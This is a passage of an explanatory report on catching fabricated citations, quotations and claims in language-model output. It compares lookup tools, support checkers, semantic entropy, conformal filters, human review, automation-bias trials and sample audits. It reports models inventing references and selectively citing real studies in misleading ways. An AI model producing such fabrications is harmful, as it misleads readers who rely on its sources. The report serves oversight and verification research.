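| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
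| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The two tools that caught nearly everything also flagged about half of the real references. HalRef flagged 75% of the real references and 73% of the bad ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart on this set. It accepts only PDFs in one conference style or a ready-made bibliography file, which may partly explain the result. Causes of error across the tools included references garbled during extraction from PDFs, incomplete databases and limits on automated queries. Of the 33 bad references, 26 came from one document, so the rates could be quite different on other documents.

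A larger test had similar results. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) built a benchmark of 2,526 references. They created most of the faulty ones by altering real entries or having a model invent new ones. Their simplest checker tested only whether a reference's DOI, the identifier that publishers assign to a paper, leads to a record. It caught only 22% of the bad references, because an invented reference may have no DOI or may include the DOI of a real paper.

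Just over half of the references in the main test were bad, far more than in a real bibliography. The next table applies the measured rates to 1,000 references, 20 of them fabricated. The researchers consider this 2% share realistic for a conference.

| Method | Fabrications caught (of 20) | Real references flagged (of 980) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI check only | 4 | 42 | 9% |
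| GPT-5.1 with three databases to search | 19 | 468 | 4% |
| Rule-based program, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for uncertain cases | 20 | 36 | 35% |

GPT-5.1 flagged so many real papers because it tended to treat a missing record in any one database as proof of fabrication, and no database covers everything. The combination in the last row did far better by settling the clear cases with fixed rules and passing only the doubtful ones to a model that could search further. The team calls these results an upper bound because it developed the rule-based program alongside the benchmark.

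Fabrications are often rarer than 2%. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.39% of references in new arXiv papers did not exist. At that rate, fewer than one in ten flags from even the best combination would be correct. Lookups are still useful because checking 40 flagged references takes much less time than checking 1,000. But the flagged references do need to be checked, because rejecting papers automatically would mostly punish innocent authors.

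A program that checks references can reduce false alarms by putting uncertain cases in a third category. The pipeline in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) scores how closely a reference matches its best candidate in the databases. It labels the reference "existing" if the match is close, "fabricated" if it is poor, and "unresolved" if it is in between. In a hand check of 100 citations, 97% of the "existing" labels and 88% of the "fabricated" ones were correct. The "unresolved" group included both real papers with incomplete records and fabricated references that partly resembled real work, so a person would still have to sort it.

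Lookups can also repair a reference before anyone sees it. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, revising a finished draft against the retrieved record improved the entries more than having the model search and write in a single step. It also made fewer entries worse, 0.8% compared with 4.8%.

### Matching quotations

To check a quotation, a program searches for it in the text of the source, ignoring differences that don't matter, such as line breaks and the shape of quotation marks. If the quotation contains an ellipsis or a word in square brackets, the program splits it there and looks for the pieces in order.

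Exact matching finds every invented quotation and every changed word if the program has the right text, so its performance depends almost entirely on access. A program can't open a ruling behind a paywall unless someone has paid for it, and a translated quotation won't match the original. Badly scanned pages cause false alarms. A developer can allow for scanning errors by accepting near matches, but the program may then accept a quotation that reverses the source's meaning, because removing "not" from a 20-word sentence leaves 95% of the words in place.

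Misattributed quotations and those taken out of context still pass, because catching them requires a judgment about meaning.

### Judging whether a passage supports a claim

Lookups would have caught few of the bad citations in Jeong's biomedical test, because most led to real papers. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a small pilot on student dissertations, also identifies false claims attached to real references as the kind of fabrication that current tools handle unreliably.

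A support checker is a program that splits an answer into claims and gives each claim to a model together with the cited passage. The model returns a probability that the passage supports the claim, and the program flags claims below a threshold, often 50%. Some checkers use a small model trained only for this task, and others use a general model with suitable instructions.

The main public test is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 29,320 claims from 11 datasets that people have labeled as supported or unsupported by a document. Its leaderboard uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Guessing scores 50%. In November 2026, the best published average was 79.5%, and the top five systems were within about a point of each other.

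In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) reached the same 79.5% by combining three unnamed commercial models. They sell the resulting product, but they fixed the system before the test, ran the test once and released every prediction. They compared the combination with each model alone on a sample of 2,992 claims.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
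|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Reader B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Reader C | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| All three combined | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

Suppose an answer system makes 1,000 claims and its sources fail to support 100 of them. At these rates, the combined checker would catch about 78 of the 100 and also flag about 158 of the 900 supported claims. If the system deleted everything flagged, the unsupported claims reaching readers would fall from 10% to about 2% of the original 1,000, but the system would also lose about a sixth of its supported claims.

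Scores vary widely between subjects. On ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists and answers with sources, the leading systems all scored between 59% and 61%, not far above guessing. Long documents are also difficult. On news articles paired with summaries of several sentences, Reader A caught 21 of 57 unsupported claims and the combined system caught 33. Many of the extra catches came from judging a summary one sentence at a time, because one wrong detail is easy to miss in an otherwise correct summary. So the checkers are weakest on some of the material where a reader without expertise most needs help.

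Reasoning models seem to be better checkers than their predecessors. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini scored higher than GPT-4o on eight of the 11 datasets. But the small gaps between the top checkers on the current leaderboard suggest that picking the newest one won't help much.

How strict to make a checker is a separate choice that greatly affects the results. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested five checkers on 208 human-labeled pairs of scientific claims and passages. The most lenient accepted 90% of supported claims and caught 54% of unsupported ones. The strictest caught 97% of unsupported claims but accepted only 25% of supported ones. On a single set of AI-written answers, the five checkers' measured rates of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to about 18%. A vendor's claim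 that 3% of its citations are unsupported therefore means little unless the vendor names the checker.

Repairing an answer after such a check also has drawbacks. In Chaganti's test of a small model, deleting failed claims, rewriting them or finding new sources for them raised the share of supported claims. But the repaired briefs cited fewer of the relevant papers, and none did better than the unrepaired brief on a score that multiplied these two measures.

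### Agreement across repeated answers

The checks described so far need a document to compare the output against. When there is none, a developer can ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. This test would have caught DeepSeek's three different birthdays for Kalai.

Simple comparison of the wording doesn't work, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues solved this with semantic entropy, which they described in *Nature* in 2024. A model first sorts the answers into groups that share a meaning, placing two answers together if each implies the other. The program then calculates

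semantic entropy = − Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of group c. The simplest estimate of p(c) is the share of the answers that fall into the group. If ten answers all mean Paris, the entropy is 0. If eight mean Paris and two mean Lyon, it is −(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2), or 0.50 with natural logarithms. Ten different birthdays give log 10, or 2.30. The program flags or withholds an answer when the entropy exceeds a chosen limit.

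Kalai and colleagues tested a crude version of this method by having GPT-5 answer twice. It stopped about 68% of the wrong answers and 14% of the right ones, a good result for a check that needs no source. But the method misses errors that the model repeats. If the model has learned a popular misconception from its training text, or consistently produces the same invented title, its answers will agree and the entropy will be zero. Repeating the question also multiplies the computation required, and long answers need splitting into separate questions.

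### A second model as reviewer

Many people ask another model, or the same one in a new conversation, to check a text for fabrications. If the reviewer can search, its review is a lookup or a support check, with the error rates already described. Otherwise, it has only its memory and the plausibility of the text to go on. Fabrications usually look plausible, because a model produced them by predicting what was likely to come next. That may be how the fake cases got past the AI reviews in *Flycatcher*.

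A model's memory can still help it judge references. Kim and colleagues asked 12 models to judge references on HALLMARK without looking anything up. These four show the range of results.

| Model | Bad references caught | Real references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% |

Claude's result is surprisingly good, but the conditions were favorable. Nearly all the real papers came from five leading machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2023, and many of them were probably in the training data. Even so, the models did worst when someone had swapped the authors or changed a word or two of the title, because detecting these changes requires exact recall.

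GPT-5.1 flagged 76% of real papers from 2024 and 2025 as fabricated, and eight of the 12 models flagged between 60% and 89%. These models were mostly mistaking unfamiliar papers for invented ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had few false alarms, perhaps because their training data are more recent and included the papers. A reviewer's memory is therefore least useful for new or obscure sources, which a model answering from memory is also most likely to get wrong.

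The results also depend on details that a user can't easily control. Rewording the instructions changed a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Between May and September 2026, Opus 4.7's false alarm rate on the same references rose from 7% to 15%, although the researchers had changed nothing. If a company tests a reviewing model once and then relies on it for a year, the model's behavior may change during that time.

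Asking a model to correct its own work is even less effective. Chaganti cites several studies in which small models could not reliably correct their own reasoning and improved only with a strong external checker.

### Why two checkers may be little better than one

Every check misses some fabrications, so using several can help, provided they don't all miss the same ones. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of fabrications, and a fabrication gets through only if both miss it. Of 100 fabrications, the first checker misses 20. If the second checker's misses are unrelated to the first's, it misses 20% of those 20, and only 4 get through. If both miss the same ones, all 20 get through.

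Most pairs fall somewhere between. If m is each checker's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

With m = 20%, this is 4% + 16% × ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 lets 12% through, three times the 4% expected if the checkers' misses were independent. A second checker can also add false alarms. If each checker wrongly flags 10% of good claims and their mistakes are independent, together they wrongly flag 19%.

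Checkers miss the same fabrications when their errors have the same cause. Two models trained on much the same web pages tend to have the same gaps in knowledge and repeat the same misconceptions. Two lookup tools that search the same database will both accept a fake reference if the database contains it, which can happen when enough papers cite the fake.

Some evidence suggests that different models make different errors. Hobbs and Hinson cite a test on 495 claims in which a small specialized model and a large general one were about equally accurate but wrong about different claims. In their own test, Readers A and B came from different companies. Of the claims that both confidently judged to be supported, only 1.3% were unsupported, compared with 22% of all claims in the benchmark. However, these were only a fifth of the claims, and probably the easy ones.

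Goo and colleagues compared three checkers on 300 cited sentences. The checkers mostly agreed on which citations were sound, but when one flagged a citation, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time. Nobody had labeled these sentences by hand, so much of the disagreement could concern false alarms rather than real faults, and it doesn't establish that the checkers make independent errors. It also doesn't show how often all three missed the same unsupported claim.

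A developer can measure how many fabrications automated checks miss by planting known ones and counting how many pass every check. Using different kinds of checks is probably the best way to keep the number that all of them miss small. A database lookup and a support checker fail for different reasons, whereas a second language model reading the same text may fail for the same reason as the first.

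### Declining to answer

A system that can't confirm an answer can decline to give it. Developers can train a model to do this by rewarding "I don't know", or they can withhold any answer whose confidence falls below a set threshold. They can also have the system answer only if it has found a passage that supports the answer.

Each method loses some right answers, as answering twice did for GPT-5, so a report of errors avoided should also give the number of right answers lost. PaperQA2, a 2024 system that searches scientific papers, shows a similar trade-off. Its published scores imply that, on a set of questions about the literature, it answered 66% correctly and 11% wrongly and declined the rest. Nine human experts got about as many right (68%) but guessed more often and got 24% wrong.

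*MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, October 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions from a research group's own collection of papers. Its reading component must produce a supporting sentence or decline to answer. With the collection available, the system got 87% of 199 questions right, against 39% for the same model on its own. The team then removed the paper behind each question. With two versions of the open model Qwen, the system declined about nine in ten of the questions it had previously answered correctly. With the smaller gpt-oss-20b, it declined about eight in ten.

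That is much better than the models did in Demir's legal test, where they often chose a holding when none was right. The tasks differ, and the developers were testing their own system, but its design probably helps. Fischer and colleagues report that they twice tried and failed to get the desired behavior through instructions before a constraint in the program's code worked.

More capable models don't necessarily decline to answer more readily. Fischer and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a set of more than 35,000 questions that have no answer because they are too vague, assume something false or concern something nobody knows. Training models to reason at greater length made them about 24% worse at abstaining on these questions. They also cite a study of medical questions in which an explicit option to abstain helped far more than a larger model or a cleverer prompt.

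### Guarantees from conformal methods

A threshold chosen by intuition does not guarantee any particular error rate. Conformal factuality, which Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced in 2024, sets the threshold so that a specified share of the answers it returns are entirely correct, and it deletes doubtful claims instead of withholding the whole answer. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

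1. Collect n answers for calibration, split them into claims, and have someone label each claim true or false.
2. Have a checker score every claim.
3. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that would remove all its false claims. If an answer has true claims scoring 0.9 and 0.5 and a false one scoring 0.7, the threshold is 0.7, because the program keeps only claims that score above it. The true claim at 0.5 is lost.
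4. Sort the n thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one at position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the error rate one is willing to accept and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. In each new answer, delete every claim that doesn't score above this threshold.

The guarantee is that

P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose there are 99 calibration answers and α is 10%, so k is 90. A new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, which is unknown. If the new answer resembles the old ones, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of falling at or below the 90th, and in those cases the filter removes every false claim. The argument holds however bad the checker is, because a bad checker leads to a higher threshold and more deletions. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 labeled answers and a 99%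 guarantee at least 99, because with fewer, k would exceed the number of labeled answers.

The guarantee is limited because an empty answer contains no false claims and therefore counts as a success. Chen and colleagues found that at strict settings the filter often deleted everything or left too little to answer the question. The filter can remove claims, but it cannot correct them or add missing information.

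The guarantee is also an average over all questions. A system could meet a 90% target by being right 99% of the time about geography and much less often about drug doses. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an extension by Cherian and colleagues that aims to make the guarantee also hold within groups of questions.

The guarantee that a target share of filtered answers will be fully correct depends on the assumption that new answers resemble the calibration answers, which statisticians call exchangeability. Chen and colleagues tested two ways this assumption can fail. When they calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and then filtered answers from another model, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, with a large drop on mathematics problems. When they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, the share fell sharply. Adding enough such false claims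 to the calibration set brought the share back to the target, but filtering then left many more answers empty because the checkers couldn't distinguish the plausible false claims from true ones.

Goo and colleagues used the same reasoning for a different guarantee, that the system would flag at least 90% of unsupported citations. They calibrated it on citations paired with the wrong passage from the right paper, and it met the target on new examples of the same kind. But it caught only 37% of claims that people had judged unsupported by a relevant passage, and only 61% even with a 98% target. Recalibrating on these harder cases restores the guarantee, but the system then also flags more sound citations.

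So the guarantee is most likely to fail on convincing fabrications, which readers also find hardest to catch. A company that wants to rely on it needs a sample of its own system's real errors, labeled by people who can recognize them, and a new sample whenever the model or the questions change. The guarantee also depends on other parts of the system. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that the method assumes the search has found the relevant evidence, and that raising the threshold can't make up for an unreliable scorer.

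### What no automatic check catches

Some claims have no authoritative record to check against. No database lists what two executives said at a private lunch, why a customer canceled an order, or the birthday of someone who has never published it. Questioning the model repeatedly will expose some of these fabrications, but only if its answers are inconsistent.

Misleading selection from real sources is harder to catch. Suppose three trials have tested a drug, and only the smallest found a benefit. A model writes that the drug reduced symptoms, cites that trial and quotes its conclusion word for word. The paper exists, the quotation matches and the passage supports the claim, so the answer passes every check. It is still misleading because it omits the other two trials, which a support checker never examines.

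Support checkers don't test whether claims are true, either. When Goo and colleagues applied one to 843 medical questions, its verdicts showed almost no agreement with whether the studies' conclusions were positive or negative. They ran this comparison as a control to confirm that the checker measures support rather than correctness. They leave selective citation and contradictory evidence to future work. To handle these problems, a program would have to find and weigh all the relevant evidence, which is what an expert reviewer does and what the user may have wanted from the chatbot.

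## What should be done when checking is costly?

Programs can check many claims with little effort, but they also flag some correct claims and can't settle those that no outside record covers. A person with limited time has to review the flagged and unsettled claims, so choosing which ones to check can matter as much as checking them carefully.

### Which claims are worth checking

Suppose a claim has a probability p of being a fabrication, and a check would reveal the fabrication with probability q. Using the fabrication would cause a loss L, and the check costs c. Without the check, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss is p × (1 − q) × L, plus the cost c. The check is therefore worthwhile when

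p × q × L > c

This assumes that a fabrication does no harm once caught and that checking never leads anyone to reject a sound claim. If false alarms are common, c should include their expected cost.

Suppose a hospital's lawyer, whose time costs $2 a minute, has a model draft a report on a medication error. The report gives the date when a ward opened, the maximum daily dose of a drug, and a court ruling on who is liable. The numbers in the table are invented.

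| Claim | p | q | L | p × q × L | c | Check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening date | 5% | 95% | $20 | $0.95 | $2 | No |
| Drug dose | 2% | 90% | $50,000 | $900 | $10 | Yes |
| Court ruling, read in full | 10% | 80% | $5,000 | $400 | $60 | Yes |

The dose is the claim least likely to be fabricated, but it is the most worth checking because an error could injure a patient. If the lawyer can't check everything, the best order is from highest to lowest (p × q × L) / c. Checking the dose saves $90 for every dollar spent, and reading the ruling saves about $7.

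Nobody knows p for a single claim, and readers are poor at estimating it. The people in Yazan's experiment checked right and wrong answers about equally often. The loss L is usually easier to judge, and it varies far more. In this example, L is 2,500 times larger for the dose than for the date, while the highest p is only five times the lowest. So a reader who has no idea which claims are fabricated can reasonably start by checking those that would do the most harm if wrong.

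Estimating the value of a check requires thinking about how people will use the claim. If the ward's opening date determined whether the patient had sued in time, the loss from a wrong date could be $50,000, and the one-minute check would be worth $2,375.

### When more review buys little

Organizations often respond to fabrications by requiring more human review, but the benefit depends on q, the chance that the reviewer notices the error. Suppose a hospital administrator with no legal training, rather than the lawyer, reads the ruling. The administrator would take an hour and notice a misused ruling only 10% of the time. This check would cost $60 and save an expected $50, so the hospital would do better to skip it or pay the lawyer.

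Adding a second weak reviewer helps less than adding the first. Moderators at arXiv stopped about 21% of non-existent references. At a similar rate, one reviewer would catch 20 of 100 fabrications. A second, equally weak reviewer would cost as much but catch only 8 more, leaving 72, if the correlation between their misses is 0.5. One reviewer with the knowledge to catch 80% would leave only 20.

Requiring two people to sign off on every document can take a lot of reviewers' time but catch few fabrications. Giving one reviewer access to the right database, or an hour instead of ten minutes, may catch more.

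### Directing attention to doubtful answers

Reviewers can also get more from their time if something points them to the answers most likely to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial of 72 doctors with training in AI. Each doctor assessed six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

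The control group saw only the recommendations. The other doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a colored light. The rating was the average of three language models' ratings. The plan registered on ClinicalTrials.Veeva under the same title lists the three as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so the model that gave the advice was also to help rate it. The light was to be red if the raters' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if their average was 100%, and orange in between.

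Doctors who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Doctors in Qazi's 2025 trial lost roughly twice as many points because of flawed advice, although the two trials used different models. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, the gain on those cases averaged about 15 points.

This is one of the more promising results for human checking, because doctors like these had been vulnerable before. But the trial is reported in a preprint, and the interval includes a gain too small to matter much. The doctors also saw both cues together, so the trial can't show whether the lights directed them to the flawed cases or the general accuracy figure made them more careful with all six.

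The overall average also doesn't show what happened when a light was wrong. A false red wastes time and may lead a doctor to reject good advice. A false green could be worse, because it gives the doctor a reason not to check. Requiring complete confidence from all three raters should make green lights rare, but the raters may all be wrong in the same way. The errors in the trial were also planted, and these may be easier for other models to detect than errors a model makes on its own.

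An example shows how good a signal has to be. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and doctors with no signal check 30 at random. If every check succeeds, they catch 3 errors on average. With a signal, they check everything it flags but only 10% of the rest.

- If the signal flags 8 of the 10 errors, the doctors catch those and, on average, 0.2 of the other two, for a total of 8.2.
- If the signal flags only 2, they catch those and 0.8 of the other eight, for a total of 2.8, which is slightly worse than having no signal.

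A signal breaks even if it flags about 22% of the errors. Most signals should do better than that on ordinary mistakes, but some could do worse on convincing fabrications, which the raters may also believe.

The signal has to be even better if people stop checking unflagged answers. Tundra Space lists a small trial from February 2026 with this design, in which seven physicians were to review 56 cases. If the software classes a case as low in uncertainty, it accepts the model's answer automatically. The physicians see only the remaining cases, along with the model's reasoning and the results of an automated audit. This could save much time, but no physician would see an error in a case that the software had wrongly classed as low in uncertainty.

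### Making people think before they accept

A different approach makes people think before they can accept an answer. Psychologists call such designs cognitive forcing functions, and doctors use some, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs with 199 people online. Participants saw photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI, not a language model, identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals.

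Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to decide on their own first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

| What participants had | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation | 8% | 56% |
| Suggestion and explanation, with forcing | 27% | 57% |

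When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of people who got the ingredient right, though people with no AI still did much better on the same meals. Forcing barely changed overall accuracy, apparently because people did worse when the AI was right. The published averages imply that in those cases people chose correctly about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. If people responded the same way to a better system, forcing would lower their overall accuracy once the system was right more than about 80% of the time. It could still be worthwhile where missing an AI error does much more harm than rejecting a correct answer.

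The participants who trusted or liked the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong. A company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction may therefore choose one that encourages overreliance. Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, though this depends on the measure. Only those people improved significantly on the complete decision, which included choosing a replacement, but they and the other participants gained about equally in finding the ingredient.

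Later tests, some of them with language models, have been less encouraging. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people in the UK and US review plans and drafts written by GPT-4o for five office tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging a draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

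According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. They led to significantly less overreliance than the "what if" questions, but none of the designs differed significantly from the control. The results are also hard to interpret, because the assumptions group had higher raw accuracy than the control group but lower odds of accurate feedback after adjusting for differences between participants. Participants considered the "what if" questions more helpful, although those who answered them accepted flawed drafts most often.

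Forcing also failed when people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Forcing may even worsen automation bias, according to *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give to language models. It cites as evidence *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), which tested designs aimed directly at hallucinations, such as having people write their own response before they saw the model's.

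The results are probably mixed partly because forcing relies on knowledge the reader already has. Buçinca's participants could recognize bread or rice in a photograph, so a pause gave them a chance to use what they knew. Making a patient guess a drug dose before seeing the chatbot's answer helps little. Forcing also delays every answer, including the right ones. A 30-second wait on 100 answers a day takes 50 minutes, which the reader could spend checking the few claims that matter most.

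### Auditing a random sample

An organization can also thoroughly check a small random sample of claims to estimate how many of the rest are fabricated. If an auditor checks 300 claims and finds none fabricated, the organization can be 95% confident that the fabrication rate is below about 1%.

The reasoning starts with a rate of exactly 1%. Each claim then has a 99% chance of being sound, and the chance that all 300 are sound is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher rate would make a clean sample even less likely. In general, after n claims with no fabrications, the highest rate compatible with the result is

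1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an auditor checks a random sample of n claims and finds no fabrications, the 95% upper confidence bound on the fabrication rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is 1% for 300 claims, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 claims with no fabrications. If the auditor finds 3 fabrications in 300 claims, the best estimate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

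These figures hold only if the audit meets some demanding conditions.

- **The sample has to be random.** Claims that customers complained about, or that looked odd to someone, will leave out the convincing fabrications.
- **The auditor has to recognize fabrications.** Finding none in 300 only limits the rate of fabrications that this auditor would notice. If the auditor catches half, the true rate could be as high as 2%. If the auditor catches a fifth, it could be 5%.
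- **The claims should come from many documents.** A model that misunderstands one case may get several claims about it wrong. If 300 claims come from ten reports, and the correlation between errors in the same report is 0.1, they carry about as much information as 77 independent claims. The limit then rises to nearly 4%.
- **The audit has to be recent.** A new model, a new document collection or a different kind of question can change the rate.

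An organization can estimate how many fabrications its auditor misses by planting some known ones in the sample. It also makes sense to sample drug doses more heavily than dates, then correct for the uneven sampling when calculating the overall fabrication rate.

A sample audit takes much less time than full review because the work doesn't grow with the number of claims. An expert who spends 20 minutes on each of 300 sampled claims needs 100 hours, whether the system produces 10,000 claims a month or a million. If the system accepts some answers automatically, the audit would also show how often those answers are wrong.

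However, an audit directly catches only a small share of fabrications. In a month with 10,000 claims, a sample of 300 finds only about 3% of them. Even if the sample contains no fabrications, there could still be as many as 100 in the full set. That many may be tolerable in film recommendations, but not in drug doses. The audit is mainly useful for estimating p in the decision rule, which the organization can then use to decide which kinds of claim need checking one by one.

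### Training models so that errors are easier to see

Developers can also try to change which errors remain for people to find. In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 4,470 judgments from 40 volunteers on short descriptions of images. Everyone spotted the mistake when a description called a cloudy sky cloudless. Only 20% noticed that nothing in the picture supported the claim that a boat was made of wood. Many people accepted that claim almost at once, as the median response took 2.3 seconds.

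A follow-up study, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, used such judgments to train models. In ordinary training for accuracy, a model earns 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. The researchers added a penalty that grows with how hard people found the question:

penalty for a wrong answer = k × (1 − a)

Here a is the share of people who judged the item correctly within 20 seconds. If everyone did, a wrong answer brings no penalty. If only 20% did, the penalty is 0.8 × k. The training program adjusts k, raising it while the model makes too many errors that people would find hard to detect.

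The researchers then collected 100 false descriptions from each of three versions of one model. Ten people judged them without knowing which version had written each one. The last column below is the share of wrong answers multiplied by the share of errors that people missed. It is only a rough guide, because the wrong answers come from test questions and the detection rates from image descriptions.

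| Version of the model | Wrong answers | Errors people caught | Rough undetected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 39% | 70% | 12% |
| Trained for accuracy only | 23% | 60% | 9% |
| Trained with the penalty | 21% | 77% | 5% |

Training for accuracy alone made the remaining errors harder to detect, but on these figures the drop in errors outweighed the drop in detection. The penalty reduced errors and made the remaining ones easier to detect.

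With ten raters, the detection rates could easily be several points off. The method has also worked only on small models that describe images, and every rater had the image to check against. A reader of a legal memo often has nothing comparable. Adapting the method to text would require finding out which false claims about law or medicine readers miss, and a judge would miss different ones than a tenant would.

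The penalty can also reduce accuracy. For two of the three models tested, a simpler version with a fixed penalty gave slightly more correct answers overall but more errors of the kind people miss. The fixed penalty might still be better for a product whose readers rarely check, because d is then low for every kind of error.

### When not to use the tool

When checking takes a long time, it is sometimes best to do the work without the model. If a model saves a lawyer five hours of drafting but the citations take nearly seven hours to check, the lawyer loses time by using it. Skipping the checks saves the five hours, but the lawyer is still responsible for anything the model made up.

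Using a model for a task is worthwhile only if the time saved outweighs the time spent checking plus the expected loss from fabrications that get through. The comparison should include the errors people make without the model, such as a tired lawyer misreading a ruling. The model is most useful where checking an answer takes much less work than producing it. Finding a half-remembered quotation can take an afternoon, but confirming it takes a minute once someone has the page. Summarizing a long contract is less suitable, because confirming that the summary omits nothing important requires reading the contract. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in total in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task.

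An organization can let a model draft prose but require that citations come from a legal database and doses from an approved drug reference. This prevents the most harmful fabrications, though the model can still misdescribe a real ruling.

People may ignore restrictions on language models, particularly if everyone around them uses the tools. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at a US university, of whom 35 used language models. Many kept using tools they distrusted because they feared falling behind colleagues. Restrictions can also take away useful help. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may have nowhere to turn but a chatbot, and a ban would remove its correct answers along with its fabrications.

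### Who should pay for checking

Viana and colleagues describe the students' checking as invisible labor because the students do it in their own time and neither the university nor the developer records it. A department that counts the hours its staff save with AI, but not the hours they spend checking it, will overestimate the benefit. The students came from one university and described their own behavior, but the incentive exists in any workplace where one person benefits from the time saved and another does the checking.

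Under the decision rule, someone who bears little of the loss may skip a check that is worth making. In the hospital example, checking the dose costs $10 and saves an expected $900. If the company that supplies the tool would bear only 1% of the loss, the check would save the company an expected $9, so it would skip the check. A patient bears most of the harm but may have a q near zero.

Competition might solve this if customers abandon unreliable products. Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, model a market in which firms buy answers from AI developers, check them and resell them. More effort lowers the hallucination rate with diminishing returns. In their numerical example, the first unit of effort would cut a rate of 20% to about 10%, and the second would cut it to about 5%. Customers can't observe the effort, but they notice every hallucination and leave for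 good after the first. A firm will therefore make an effort e only if

cost of e ≤ δ × (hallucination rate without effort − rate with e) × V

where V is the value of keeping the customer and δ is how much the firm cares about future income. If δ is zero, no firm checks anything. Otherwise, firms check more when more of their customers have a lot to lose, so the model predicts better-checked and more expensive answers in law and medicine.

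The assumption that customers notice every hallucination is wrong where human checking is weak. If they notice only a share d, the right-hand side is multiplied by d, holding V fixed. A firm whose customers notice 5% of fabrications has a twentieth of the incentive to prevent them. If customers notice none, the firm behaves as if it had no future income to protect. Competition therefore protects expert customers much better than those who can't spot errors and most need protection, unless someone else detects the errors and publishes the results. Independent auditors could do this by checking samples of outputs.

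There is a good case for assigning each check to whoever can do it with the least effort. A developer can add a citation lookup once for every user, whereas 10,000 readers who each spend two minutes on lookups use more than 330 hours. Only developers can change how a model is trained, but they don't know whether a particular date will appear in a school essay or decide a lawsuit. The organization that deploys the tool does know, and it can pay for databases, expert reviewers and audits. Readers are best placed to check facts about themselves, such as their allergies or what they told their employer. Asking them to check a clinical trial as well mostly shifts the blame to them and does little to reduce the risk.

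Courts have so far tended to hold the deploying organization or the professional responsible, as in *Moffatt* and *Farris*. European law will add duties that apply before any harm occurs. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

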